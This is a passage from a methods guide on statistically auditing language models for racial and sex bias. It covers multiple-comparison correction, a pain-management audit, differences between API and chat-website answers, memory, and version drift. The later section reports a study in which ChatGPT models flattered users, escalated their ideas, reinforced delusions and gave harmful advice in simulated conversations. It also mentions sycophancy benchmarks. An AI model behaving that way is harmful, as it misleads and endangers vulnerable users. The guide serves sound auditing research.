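| 7 | 0.350 | 0.04375 | No |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.05000 | No |

The largest p-value within its threshold ranks fourth, so the auditor reports the first four differences, including the third, whose p-value is above its own threshold. The auditor would report five differences without correction and one with either Bonferroni or Holm. The guarantee of the procedure used here holds when the tests are independent and under some forms of positive correlation.

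An auditor who runs many equivalence tests and lists only the groups that passed needs to correct for multiple testing. The correction is unnecessary for a claim that every gap lies within the margin, because that claim requires every test to pass.

### The pain-management audit

Studies have repeatedly found that American doctors treat pain less in racial minority patients than in white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested language models for the same disparity, and their audit produced all three verdicts.

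In Study 1, four open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters assessed six invented patients, with conditions such as a broken thigh bone or a migraine. Each model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller. Each patient appeared in every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The prompt either stated race and sex or gave only a name, with two names for each combination. Young and Matthews compared each patient with a white man who had the same condition, using the same random seed (a number that sets the random draws).

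A pilot had also included the patient's own pain rating. The models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so the pilot could not have revealed bias in assessment. Young and Matthews removed the rating from the main experiment. Even then, Llama 3.2 3B gave each condition one fixed score for every patient and every repeat, so its gap of exactly zero is little evidence about fairness.

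No difference in Study 1 survived Holm's correction. The largest gap in pain ratings was 0.12 points, and when the analysis treated the six cases as a sample of possible cases, every gap in these ratings was equivalent to zero within 1 point. For strong opioids, the same analysis gave intervals reaching −25 and +20 percentage points, which were too wide to support a conclusion.

Using two names per group also prevented a likely mistake. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but almost all of the gap came from one reference name, Greg Baker. The other patients scored 0.133 points higher than Baker on average, but only 0.010 higher than the second white man, Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they present it as a possible explanation.

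Study 2 covered 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 24 configurations. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. All 24 configurations assessed the six earlier patients, and 17 of them also assessed 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. On the Q-Pain cases, the models decided whether to offer an opioid and whether to give the low or high dose. The table shows how narrow the study's bounds were on the 238 differences for each outcome.

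| Outcome on Q-Pain | Within the wider margin | Within the tighter margin | Smallest margin covering all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 within 0.5 points | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 percentage points | 170 within 5 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose given | 222 within 10 percentage points | 118 within 5 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

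The main margin for pain ratings was 1 point, half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important. Young and Matthews call this margin generous for comparing groups, so they also reported tighter margins. The bounds on opioid offers are weaker than they look because nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to the white man in at least 95% of answers, which left little room for anyone to receive more offers.

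Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Nearly half (672) had almost no chance of remaining significant because they came from the six invented cases, and a sign-reversal test on six differences cannot produce a p-value below 0.031. A rough calculation from the published p-values shows that leaving these comparisons out would not have changed the result, since none of the Q-Pain differences would have been significant after correction on their own.

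Whether a difference is statistically significant depends on which tests the auditor groups together for correction. When Young and Matthews applied Holm's correction separately to each set of seven patient comparisons, six differences remained significant. In all six, the prompt stated the patient's race, and the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. The largest gap in ratings was 0.17 points, for Black women assessed by Beam, an open model released in October 2026. A hospital that had already chosen Beam might correct only for that model's 42 Q-Pain comparisons, which would give this difference a p-value of about 0.03. That p-value would not be valid for someone who found the difference by searching all the configurations for the most striking result.

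Models and settings made more difference than the patient's identity. The largest gap between patients in opioid offers was 10.3 percentage points. Gemma 3 12B gave the white man the high dose in 6% of its answers, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. Turning on reasoning made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offer opioids 9 to 13 points less often. A 16-bit copy of Gemma 3 12B, accessed through an API, gave the high dose 23 to 25 points more often than a compressed 4-bit copy on the researchers' own computer. Those two copies also differed in provider, serving software and prompt template, so compression may not be the cause. An audit of one configuration therefore provides little assurance about another, even when both use the same model.

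The findings apply to short prompts with answers in a fixed format. They do not show how the models would treat patients in long medical records or conversations.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

Suppose the true gap between two groups is 2 percentage points, and an auditor collects 200 answers from each group. The standard error is about 5 points, so an estimate must be about 10 points or more to be significant, and any significant estimate will overstate the gap at least fivefold.

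Such an audit has only about a 7% chance of a significant result. Significant estimates average about 12 points in size, six times the true gap, and about 13% of them favour the wrong group. The estimation method is unbiased, but reporting only the estimates that pass the significance threshold exaggerates the gap. With enough answers for 80% power, significant estimates would overstate it by only about an eighth on average.

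Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false findings, but it makes the surviving estimates more exaggerated because they have to be even larger to pass the stricter threshold. An auditor who finds a surprisingly large gap in a small study should test it again with new prompts and use the second estimate of its size.

Partial pooling can reduce the exaggeration among groups, just as it does among scenarios. Suppose the average gap across many groups is 1 point and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points. If one group's estimated gap is 12 points with a standard error of 5, pooling reduces the estimate to 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.1 to 6.2. If the auditor collected enough answers to reduce the standard error to 1 point and the estimated gap stayed at 12, pooling would reduce the estimate only to 9.8 points.

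### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor who can choose groups, outcomes, exclusions and statistical tests after seeing the data can find a significant result without deliberately looking for one. *Preregistration* limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the auditor publishes or deposits a dated plan that lists the prompts, the main comparisons, the margin, the correction and the rules for excluding answers. The auditor should also state in the plan what they will conclude from an interval that contains both zero and the margin.

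Young and Matthews did not preregister either study. They finalized their hypotheses after seeing the results of Study 1, and added that study's equivalence tests after a review of the first draft. For Study 2, they put the analysis script under version control before data collection finished, but looked at interim results while testing it. One corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although its data had not changed. The script drew random numbers for all the tests from one shared stream, so adding another model altered the result. They disclosed the problem, gave each test its own random numbers and increased the draws from 10,000 to 200,000.

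The example shows how an innocent technical choice can move a result across the 5% significance threshold. A preregistered plan would have made it harder to choose between the two versions based on their results, but it would not have narrowed the opioid intervals, because a plan adds no data. Auditors can still explore results outside the plan if they label them as exploratory and retest anything important.

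### The case against strict correction

Strict correction for multiple comparisons can make an audit miss real harm. Suppose a product treats one group 10 percentage points worse, and the auditor collects 400 answers for each group. A single test has about an 81% chance of detecting the gap. If the audit includes 50 comparisons and applies Bonferroni, the chance falls to 32%. Adding more groups to an audit that uses this correction therefore makes harm to each group harder to detect.

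Partial pooling has a similar drawback, because it can make a product's treatment of a group with little data look ordinary when it is unusually bad. A missed gap harms the group, while a false alarm mainly takes up the company's time and damages its reputation. On this view, an auditor should accept more false alarms, particularly for groups that already face discrimination.

False alarms can harm users too. If a company changes its product to remove a gap that does not exist, it may create a real gap in the other direction or spend its effort on the wrong group. An audit that reports dozens of chance findings also gives the company an easy reason to dismiss the true ones.

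Auditors can enlarge a small sample more easily than housing researchers or employers, who cannot produce more applicants from a small group. An auditor can send as many prompts for a rare group as for a common one, although finding enough suitable names may be difficult. Extra prompts can be inexpensive, as Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for their API answers. The auditor can therefore screen all 50 comparisons at the ordinary 5% level, then retest the few suspicious-looking ones with fresh prompts, correcting for multiple comparisons only among those few.

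In the example, the screening would flag the real gap 81% of the time, and it would also flag two or three false gaps on average. If the second round used 1,000 new answers per group and corrected for four comparisons, it would confirm a flagged 10-point gap about 98% of the time. The two rounds together would find the harm about 79% of the time, compared with 32% under the one-stage correction. The second estimate would also be far less exaggerated than the first.

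If the auditor has a specific reason to suspect harm to one group, such as user complaints, they can name that comparison as the main test in advance and not correct it for the other comparisons. When the budget allows only one round, the auditor should publish the estimate and interval for every group and mark the wide intervals "no conclusion". Readers can then see for which groups the audit could not rule out a large gap, and where the next audit should collect more data.

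## Whether tests through the API describe the chat product

Most of the audits described so far used the API, which skips a chat website's hidden instructions, memory, routing and filters. A large API audit can therefore produce precise results about a system that few members of the public use. Several recent studies have measured the difference between these two *access surfaces*, or ways of reaching the system, by sending identical prompts through both.

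### Why most auditors use the API

Testing through the API is cheap, as the salary audit by Geiger and colleagues showed, and fast. In *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), seven trained people collected 1,140 answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview between 25 June and 20 July 2026. The researchers ran a parallel test of comparable models through the APIs in a single day.

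The API also gives the auditor more control. A request can specify the model version, turn web search on or off, and start without any memory. On a website, the auditor may not even know which model is answering. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, found that ChatGPT did not show logged-out users which model had answered. When they asked the chatbot, it named gpt-5.6-luna, but they had no way to check this.

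An auditor can add instructions, a search tool or an invented memory note to an API request. But the company keeps most of its own instructions and settings secret, so the auditor has to guess at them.

### Collecting answers from a website

Researchers usually test the chat product by writing a program that controls an ordinary browser. The program opens a new conversation, enters the prompt, waits for the answer and saves the page. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) had their program type the prompts because one website turned long pasted text into a file attachment. If an answer was still incomplete after ten minutes, the program tried again in a new conversation. It kept refusals as answers, since retrying them would have hidden how often the product refuses.

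Location can affect search results, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent all their requests from Dutch internet addresses and set the browser's time zone to match. They used a new browser profile for every prompt. They sent the same prompt to the API after the website's answer arrived, typically 0.17 seconds later.

Automated prompting of a website can fail, and the site's terms may forbid it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) could not get automated prompts past the websites' defences, so they entered 200 prompts by hand, much as Harvey and colleagues had done with Rufus. Auditors should count failed submissions in every cell, because dropping them can create a false gap between names if submissions fail more often for one name than another.

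### Seven systems tested both ways

Wang and colleagues compared the two routes for GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, three Claude models and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. They used nine *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule) covering factual knowledge, social bias, general abilities such as mathematics, and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. They sent each question five times through each route between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

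They tried to keep everything except the route the same:

1. **Accounts.** They created five ChatGPT Enterprise, three Claude Pro and three Google AI Pro accounts, with identical settings within each company, and rotated the trials among them.
2. **Browser.** Each trial used a new browser profile with no cookies or other stored data.
3. **Memory and tools.** They turned off memory and chat history, and on ChatGPT and Claude they also turned off web search and other tools. Gemini's website had no switch for search, so they added a sentence to every Gemini prompt, on both routes, asking the model not to use it.
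4. **Timing.** The program loaded the same question on every website and API connection, waited until all were ready, and then submitted them within seconds of each other. An update to the model was therefore likely to affect both routes.
5. **Scoring.** They reduced website answers to plain text and scored both sets with the same software. In a manual check of 1,280 answers, a researcher agreed with the software on 98.7%.

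According to the paper's methods section, every question started a new conversation, but according to an appendix, the 200 social bias questions were asked one after another in a single session. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the researchers reran these questions in separate conversations for two systems and the scores changed by less than 1 percentage point.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API than on the websites (interval 1.2 to 5.6). Test-retest agreement, the chance that two answers to the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the websites. The websites therefore had a higher instability floor, about 5% compared with 3%. An auditor who measures the floor through the API may mistake some of a website's ordinary randomness for an effect of the cue.

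The gap between API and website scores varied widely around the averages, so no single correction would turn an API score into a website score. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on its website than through the API in the sycophancy test, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19.0 points lower on its website in a test of what pronouns refer to. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no difference on two benchmarks, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 3 points higher on its website in a sentence-completion test.

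### Trying to reproduce the website through the API

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the websites by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions for five systems. These copies may have been incomplete or out of date. Adding them lowered test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' level.

Adding the instructions did not close the accuracy gap between the API and the website. The reported average absolute gap was 6.5 points without them and 6.4 with them. A plain average of the published gaps is lower, at 3.8 and 4.2 points, but also shows no improvement. In some cases the instructions made the gap much larger. On the sentence-completion test, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on the website and 88.3% through the API, but only 63.0% through the API with the instructions.

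Changing the temperature, or limiting sampling to the more probable tokens, had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight. The researchers varied one setting at a time on two benchmarks, so they could not rule out that a combination of settings would bring the API's accuracy closer to the chat product's.

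The model itself may also have differed. Companies do not reveal which version of a model answers on the website, so Wang and colleagues matched systems by the names on the screen and the companies' documentation. If a website used a compressed copy of the model, for example, part of the gap would come from the model rather than the software around it. Their comparison is strong evidence that the API and the website behave differently, but it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the software.

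### Results for social bias

To test social bias, Wang and colleagues used 200 questions from BBQ, a benchmark in which a short story mentions two people from different groups. The model has to choose one of them or answer that there is not enough information. Accuracy was 93.3% through the API and 91.1% on the websites, a gap of 2.2 points (interval 1.3 to 3.1). Six of the seven systems did worse on the website, Claude Haiku 4.5 by the most (4.6 points), while GPT 5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better.

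*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in the opposite direction for GPT-5.3 Instant on the same benchmark. Without web search, the model scored 81.9% through the API and 79.1% on the website, though chance could explain this gap (p = 0.06). The study used a different sample of questions and the logged-out website, whereas Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts. Either difference could have changed the result, so an auditor should not assume that a website is more or less biased than the API.

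Encarnación and colleagues also tested both the website and the API with and without web search. On SafetyBench, a benchmark of safety questions, the website scored 2.6 points lower than the API when search was off and 3.8 points higher when it was on. An auditor who compared the two under only one search setting would have missed this reversal.

They also checked whether the product's randomness could explain the differences. On BBQ without search, two answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time within the API and 10.0% within the website. An API answer and a website answer disagreed 13.0% of the time. The route therefore changed some answers, but most of the disagreement would have occurred even within a single route.

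None of these figures measures a gap between groups. A model can get a BBQ question wrong by following a stereotype, going against one, or answering that information is missing when the story contains it, so two routes could have the same accuracy while one favours men and the other favours women.

### Sensitive statements, health questions and cited sources

Lipphardt and colleagues tested whether chat websites moderate content more strictly than APIs. In October 2025, they sent 100 statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate and crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the website and the API. Judges then decided which answer in each pair was more restricted. The table shows for how many statements each judge found one route stricter.

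| Judge | Gemini: API stricter | Gemini: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

All the judges found the website stricter more often than the API, and Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that websites consistently moderate more. But by McNemar's test, only Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements differ clearly from an even split. The p-values are 0.12 and 0.47 for GPT-4o's judgements and above 0.6 for the researchers'. Claude's judgements about moderation in ChatGPT matched the researchers' on only 14% of the statements.

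A separate classifier, which judged each answer on its own, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. Gemini's website was more lenient than its API, with 78% of answers moderated compared with 89%. The researchers also sent each statement only once by each route, so they had no instability floor for comparison. The study is therefore weak evidence that the websites are stricter, but it does show that the answers differed in length. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the website.

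Health advice also differs between the website and the API, though more in style than in medical content. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 questions from real patients to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times through the website and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, 76% of answers from the website included a request for more information, compared with 54% from the API. With GPT-5.4, the difference reversed, to 52% and 77%. The difference in readability also reversed, so a correction estimated for one model can be in the wrong direction for its successor.

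The medical concepts in the answers varied less. For GPT-5.3, two answers shared about 65% of their concepts when they came from the same route and 62% when they came from different ones.

Pu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health, a part of the website for personal health questions. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. An audit that compares users asking about themselves with users asking about a relative could therefore be comparing two different products.

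Some of the largest differences between the API and the chat product are in the sources they cite. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 shopping questions through both routes. On average, of the websites cited in either answer, 12.0% appeared in both for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference may not come from the route, because cited sources also change when the same question is repeated. Pu and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-5.4's health answers, which shared 39% of their cited sites within the same route and 30% across the two routes.

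*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared the news sources cited by ChatGPT's website and by the API. The website cited more mainstream outlets and more publishers with licensing agreements, while the API tended to cite encyclopedias and lesser-known sources. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study covered more than 24,000 answers to German-language news questions. Two outlets owned by Axel Springer, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, made up about 13% of the website's references and 2% of the API's. An auditor studying which publishers or shops a chat product recommends therefore needs data from the product's website.

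### Free and paid subscriptions

A website's answers may also depend on what the user pays. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) simulated 1,320 health conversations with three models, using GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-chat to represent free access and GPT-5.2-thinking to represent a paid subscription. Answers averaged 227 words with GPT-4o, 305 with GPT-5.2-chat and 423 with GPT-5.2-thinking. An automatic classifier gave the paid model the highest scores for gender, age and religious bias.

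These scores are poor evidence of unequal treatment. Scherr's prompts did not vary the user's group, so the study could not measure a gap between groups. On conversations about the same topic, the classifier's scores for gender bias correlated at 0.94 with its scores for "length bias", which suggests the classifier hardly distinguished between the two. Scherr also collected every answer through the API with custom instructions, so the study compared three models rather than three subscriptions.

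An auditor would test subscriptions directly by opening several accounts at each level and sending the same prompts through the website. Crossing subscription level with the name would show whether the gap between Jake and Jamal differs for paying users. The result would reflect the whole package a subscriber buys, which may include a different model, larger quotas and more memory.

### When the route changes a gap between groups

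A fairness audit usually concerns the difference between two groups, and that difference can be the same in the API and on the website even if every answer changes. Suppose a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor in 70% of API answers to Jake and 64% of those to Jamal. The table compares the API with three possible websites (all the figures are invented).

| | Jake | Jamal | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
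| API | 70% | 64% | 67% | 6 points |
| Website A | 60% | 54% | 57% | 6 points |
| Website B | 63% | 51% | 57% | 12 points |
| Website C | 54% | 60% | 57% | −6 points |

On average, all three websites recommend a doctor 10 percentage points less often than the API does. On website A, the rate is 10 points lower for both men, so the API gives the right gap between them. On website B, the rate is 7 points lower for Jake and 13 points lower for Jamal. The gap is therefore 12 points on the website but 6 through the API, so the interaction between access surface and name is 6 points, and an API audit would show only half of the website's gap. On website C, the gap is reversed, so an auditor using the API would identify the wrong man as disadvantaged.

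An auditor cannot tell these websites apart by comparing average scores. The 3.4-point difference that Wang and colleagues found is therefore not a reason to accept or reject an API audit of names, and the auditor has to measure the interaction instead.

An interaction could arise if a filter reacted to a stated religion, or if the hidden instructions told the model to ignore the user's identity. It could also arise from a change unrelated to groups. If a website recommended a doctor in nearly every answer, both groups' rates would approach 100% and the gap would disappear.

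In OpenAI's study of names, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates depended on whether the name came from memory or from custom instructions. This is the clearest evidence that a product's layers can interact with a cue. None of the API and website comparisons above tested whether a cue's effect differs between the two.

### A two-stage design

An auditor can combine the API's low cost with a direct test of the website.

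1. Run a large API experiment with many scenarios and names. Use it to estimate the gaps and to choose which ones to check on the website.
2. Select a smaller set of prompts for the website. Include the scenarios with the largest gaps, and also a random sample of the others.
3. Submit each selected prompt to the website and the API at the same time, in random order, with every name in every scenario. Score all the answers without showing the grader which route they came from.
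4. Subtract the API's gap from the website's gap to estimate the interaction. For an overall figure, weight the two groups of scenarios to match the full set.

For a yes-or-no answer with rates near 50%, the standard error of the interaction is approximately

√(0.5/w + 0.5/a),

where w is the number of website answers per name and a is the number of API answers per name. The table assumes 5,000 API answers per name. The last column uses the limit that Wang and colleagues set for their own collection, 150 prompts every three hours.

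| Website answers per name | Standard error | Smallest interaction detectable with 80% power | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.6 points | 12.8 points | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points | 40 hours |
| 2,600 | 1.7 points | 4.8 points | 104 hours |

With 250 website answers per name, the auditor would probably miss the interaction on website B. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 1,400 answers per name. More API answers would hardly help, since the website answers cause most of the uncertainty.

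The calculation treats answers as independent, so the real requirement may be higher. Using the same names and scenarios on both routes reduces this problem, because any effect of a particular name that is the same on both routes cancels out of the interaction.

To show that the API can stand in for the website, the auditor needs an equivalence test. If there is no interaction, 2,600 website answers per name give about an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 5 points. When the test is inconclusive, the auditor should report the website's gap from the website answers alone, even if the interval is wide. Using API data to narrow the interval would assume that the two gaps are similar, which the test has not shown.

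The random sample in the second step can also find gaps that exist only on the website, which the auditor would miss by checking only the scenarios that showed a gap through the API. But a small random sample can miss a problem confined to a few scenarios. The auditor can use the simultaneous API answers to check whether the model has changed since the first stage.

The comparison also applies only to the kind of session the auditor used. Results from new, logged-out sessions in the Netherlands may not hold for subscribers in the United States.

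### Memory and personalisation

Auditors usually try to keep the product's memory from affecting the test. Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of that memory. ChatGPT Health did not offer this mode at the time, so they deleted each conversation immediately after saving the answer. Such precautions cannot exclude every form of personalisation, since a website may still use the visitor's location or browser details.

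A clean account resembles that of a first-time user. Regular users' accounts may contain their names, jobs and earlier questions, and the product may use these details. Encarnación and colleagues describe an earlier study by Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo that compared API answers with those logged-in users received on 13 prompts and found differences. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. An audit that switches memory off cannot test for this kind of harm.

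An auditor can test whether memory affects a chat product's answers by making it a factor in the experiment. One level might be an empty memory, another a stored note with the name Jake, and a third the same note with the name Jamal. A note without a name, such as one about a favourite sport, would show whether stored text changes the answers even when it contains no name. Before sending the test prompts, the auditor should check the product's list of saved memories to confirm that it stored the intended text.

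Stored notes are easy to control, but real memories come from conversations. An auditor can imitate this by holding the same conversations on every account and changing only the name.

Prompts sent from the same account are not independent evidence about accounts in general. Wang and colleagues sent the same social bias questions from three ChatGPT accounts, which scored 90.7%, 93.8% and 93.9%. Chance could explain this spread (p = 0.08). If the accounts really differed this much, a comparison of three Jake accounts with three Jamal accounts would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from account differences alone, and sending more prompts would not reduce it.

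The auditor can reduce this error by using both names on every account. Half of the accounts start with Jake and half with Jamal, and the auditor clears the memory before switching. Differences between accounts then cancel out. This works only if clearing the memory removes the first name completely, so the auditor should also compare the Jake and Jamal answers collected before the switch.

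## Repeating an audit after the product has changed

Companies change their chat products without warning and eventually withdraw old models, so an audit can go out of date before anyone has checked it. Another researcher can check a published audit in three ways:

- Reanalyse the saved answers, which can reveal mistakes in the scoring or the statistics.
- Send the same prompts to the same version again, which shows whether the original answers were typical of that version.
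- Send the prompts to a later version, which shows whether the finding still holds.

Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't send it any more prompts. They can still reanalyse any answers the auditor saved, or test a later version. But if the later version gives a different result, they can't tell whether the product changed or the original finding was wrong. Open models avoid this problem, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it.

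Models can become unavailable quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 models named in a study were unavailable within three months of the study's measurements. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 74,029 papers in computational linguistics. Of those that used closed models, a third used at least one version that the company has since shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact *snapshot*, a fixed version that usually has a date in its name.

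Even when the original model is still available, a rerun often fails for other reasons. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and could reproduce only two, and those only partly. The most common obstacles included missing files, poor documentation and faulty code.

### An early demonstration of drift

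*Version drift* is change in a product's behaviour over time, whether or not the company announces it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
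| Writes code that passes the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that passes after removal of any other text | 52% | 70% |

Some of the drift exceeded the models' ordinary randomness. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey changed. When the researchers ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one.

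The two rows on code measure different things. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, so the testing software rejected it. With the marks removed, GPT-4 did better in June than in March, but the test had only 50 problems, so chance could explain much of the rise. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of an early version of the study, objected that the researchers had counted this formatting change as a drop in performance.

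The critics also pointed out that every number in the original mathematics test was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, all without a factor below 30, the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues later added composites without that restriction, and the March snapshot scored 84% on the combined test. By a rough calculation, about 95% of composites in the range have a factor below 30, so the model could often succeed just by recognising that a number was even. GPT-4's behaviour did change, but the apparent size of the change depends heavily on which numbers are tested.

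A change in answer format can also distort an audit of names. Suppose the old version suggested "$95" and the new one suggests "$90 to $100". A scoring program that accepts only a single figure will discard the new answers, and it may discard more of them for one name than for the other. Auditors should read a sample of answers from each version before comparing scores.

### A reversal within two months

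Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different names, whereas *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a change in ChatGPT while the name stayed the same. The study used 14 opening messages to test how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Five messages suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracies, and four explored speculative ideas such as AI consciousness.

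An open model, Kimi K2, played the user. Each opening message began one 20-turn conversation with ChatGPT-4o and one with ChatGPT-5, both on the website and through the API. In total, there were 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. On the website, research assistants copied the messages between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply. They looked for four positive behaviours (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject to something safer, and suggesting outside help) and four negative ones (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion, and harmful advice). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per reply according to the human graders, with standard errors in brackets.

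| Model and access surface | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

On the website, ChatGPT-5 scored 5.1 points lower than ChatGPT-4o for negative behaviour (95% interval roughly 2.4 to 7.9). ChatGPT-4o scored 5.3 points worse through the API than on the website (about 1.4 to 9.2). ChatGPT-5's differences between the API and the website could be due to chance.

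The averages don't show changes within conversations. On the website, ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation continued.

The graders agreed only moderately. The two assistants' overall scores for positive and negative behaviour correlated at 0.52, and each assistant's scores correlated with GPT-5's at about 0.65. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main results were the same whichever grader's scores they used.

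To look for drift, they compared their API conversations from early October 2025 with mid-August conversations from SpiralBench, the benchmark on which they had based their method. They used only the 14 opening messages that the two sets shared, and GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October the balance had reversed by a similar factor, while ChatGPT-4o had barely changed. They accessed ChatGPT-5 under the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, which pointed to whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time, so OpenAI could replace the model without changing the name.

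Fourteen conversations per date can be enough to detect such a large change. If the results for 12 of 14 opening messages change in the same direction, a sign test is significant at the 5% level. The stable result for ChatGPT-4o makes a fault in the procedure less likely, since a change in the simulated user or the grader would probably have affected both models.

The size of the reversal is less certain. The human graders found only 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative in October, so the tenfold figure depends partly on the grader. Each opening message was used in only one conversation at each date, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of a particular message from ordinary variation between conversations. Two dates also can't show when the change happened or whether it lasted. Kirgis and colleagues' results for ChatGPT-4o still held over the same two months, although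 they write that rapid changes make the attention to benchmarking "practically for naught".

### Keeping an update out of the comparison

An update during data collection can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a chatbot recommends a doctor to 60% of users regardless of their name, and an update lowers the rate by 5 percentage points. An auditor sends 1,000 prompts with each name. The table compares two orders of testing and adds a case where the update affects the names differently.

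| Order of testing | Jake | Jamal | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Jake prompts before the update, all Jamal prompts after it | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Half of each name's prompts before and half after | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0 points |
| Half before and half after, but Jamal's rate falls by 10 points | 57.5% | 55% | 2.5 points |

In the first row, the estimated gap includes the whole 5-point shift. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the auditor would report a significant difference that came entirely from the update.

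The auditor can prevent this by *interleaving* the names in short blocks of time. For example, the 2,000 prompts could form 20 blocks of 100, each with 50 prompts per name in random order. An update between two blocks then affects both names equally. If an update comes during a block, the error is largest when all of that block's Jake prompts come before it and all of its Jamal prompts come after, but the overall gap is then off by only 5/20 = 0.25 points.

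If the update affects the two names differently, interleaving does not remove that difference. In the third row, the gap was zero before the update and 5 points after it, so the estimate of 2.5 points is wrong for both periods. If the auditor recorded the time of every request, they can compare the gaps before and after the update. That comparison is an interaction, and its standard error here is about 4.4 points, so the auditor would probably miss the change. To detect it, they would need a much larger sample or a second round of testing.

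The grader can also drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* argues that a model grader's biases cancel out of a comparison between two dates if they are the same at both. An auditor should therefore grade the answers from all dates together, in random order, with one version of the grader. If the company withdraws that version between rounds, the auditor can regrade the saved answers with its replacement.

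### Testing whether a product has changed

To find out whether the product has changed, an auditor can send *sentinel prompts*, a fixed set of prompts repeated at regular intervals. The answers will vary even if the product hasn't changed, because they are generated randomly, so the auditor needs a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one that uses only the text of the answers.

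The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates

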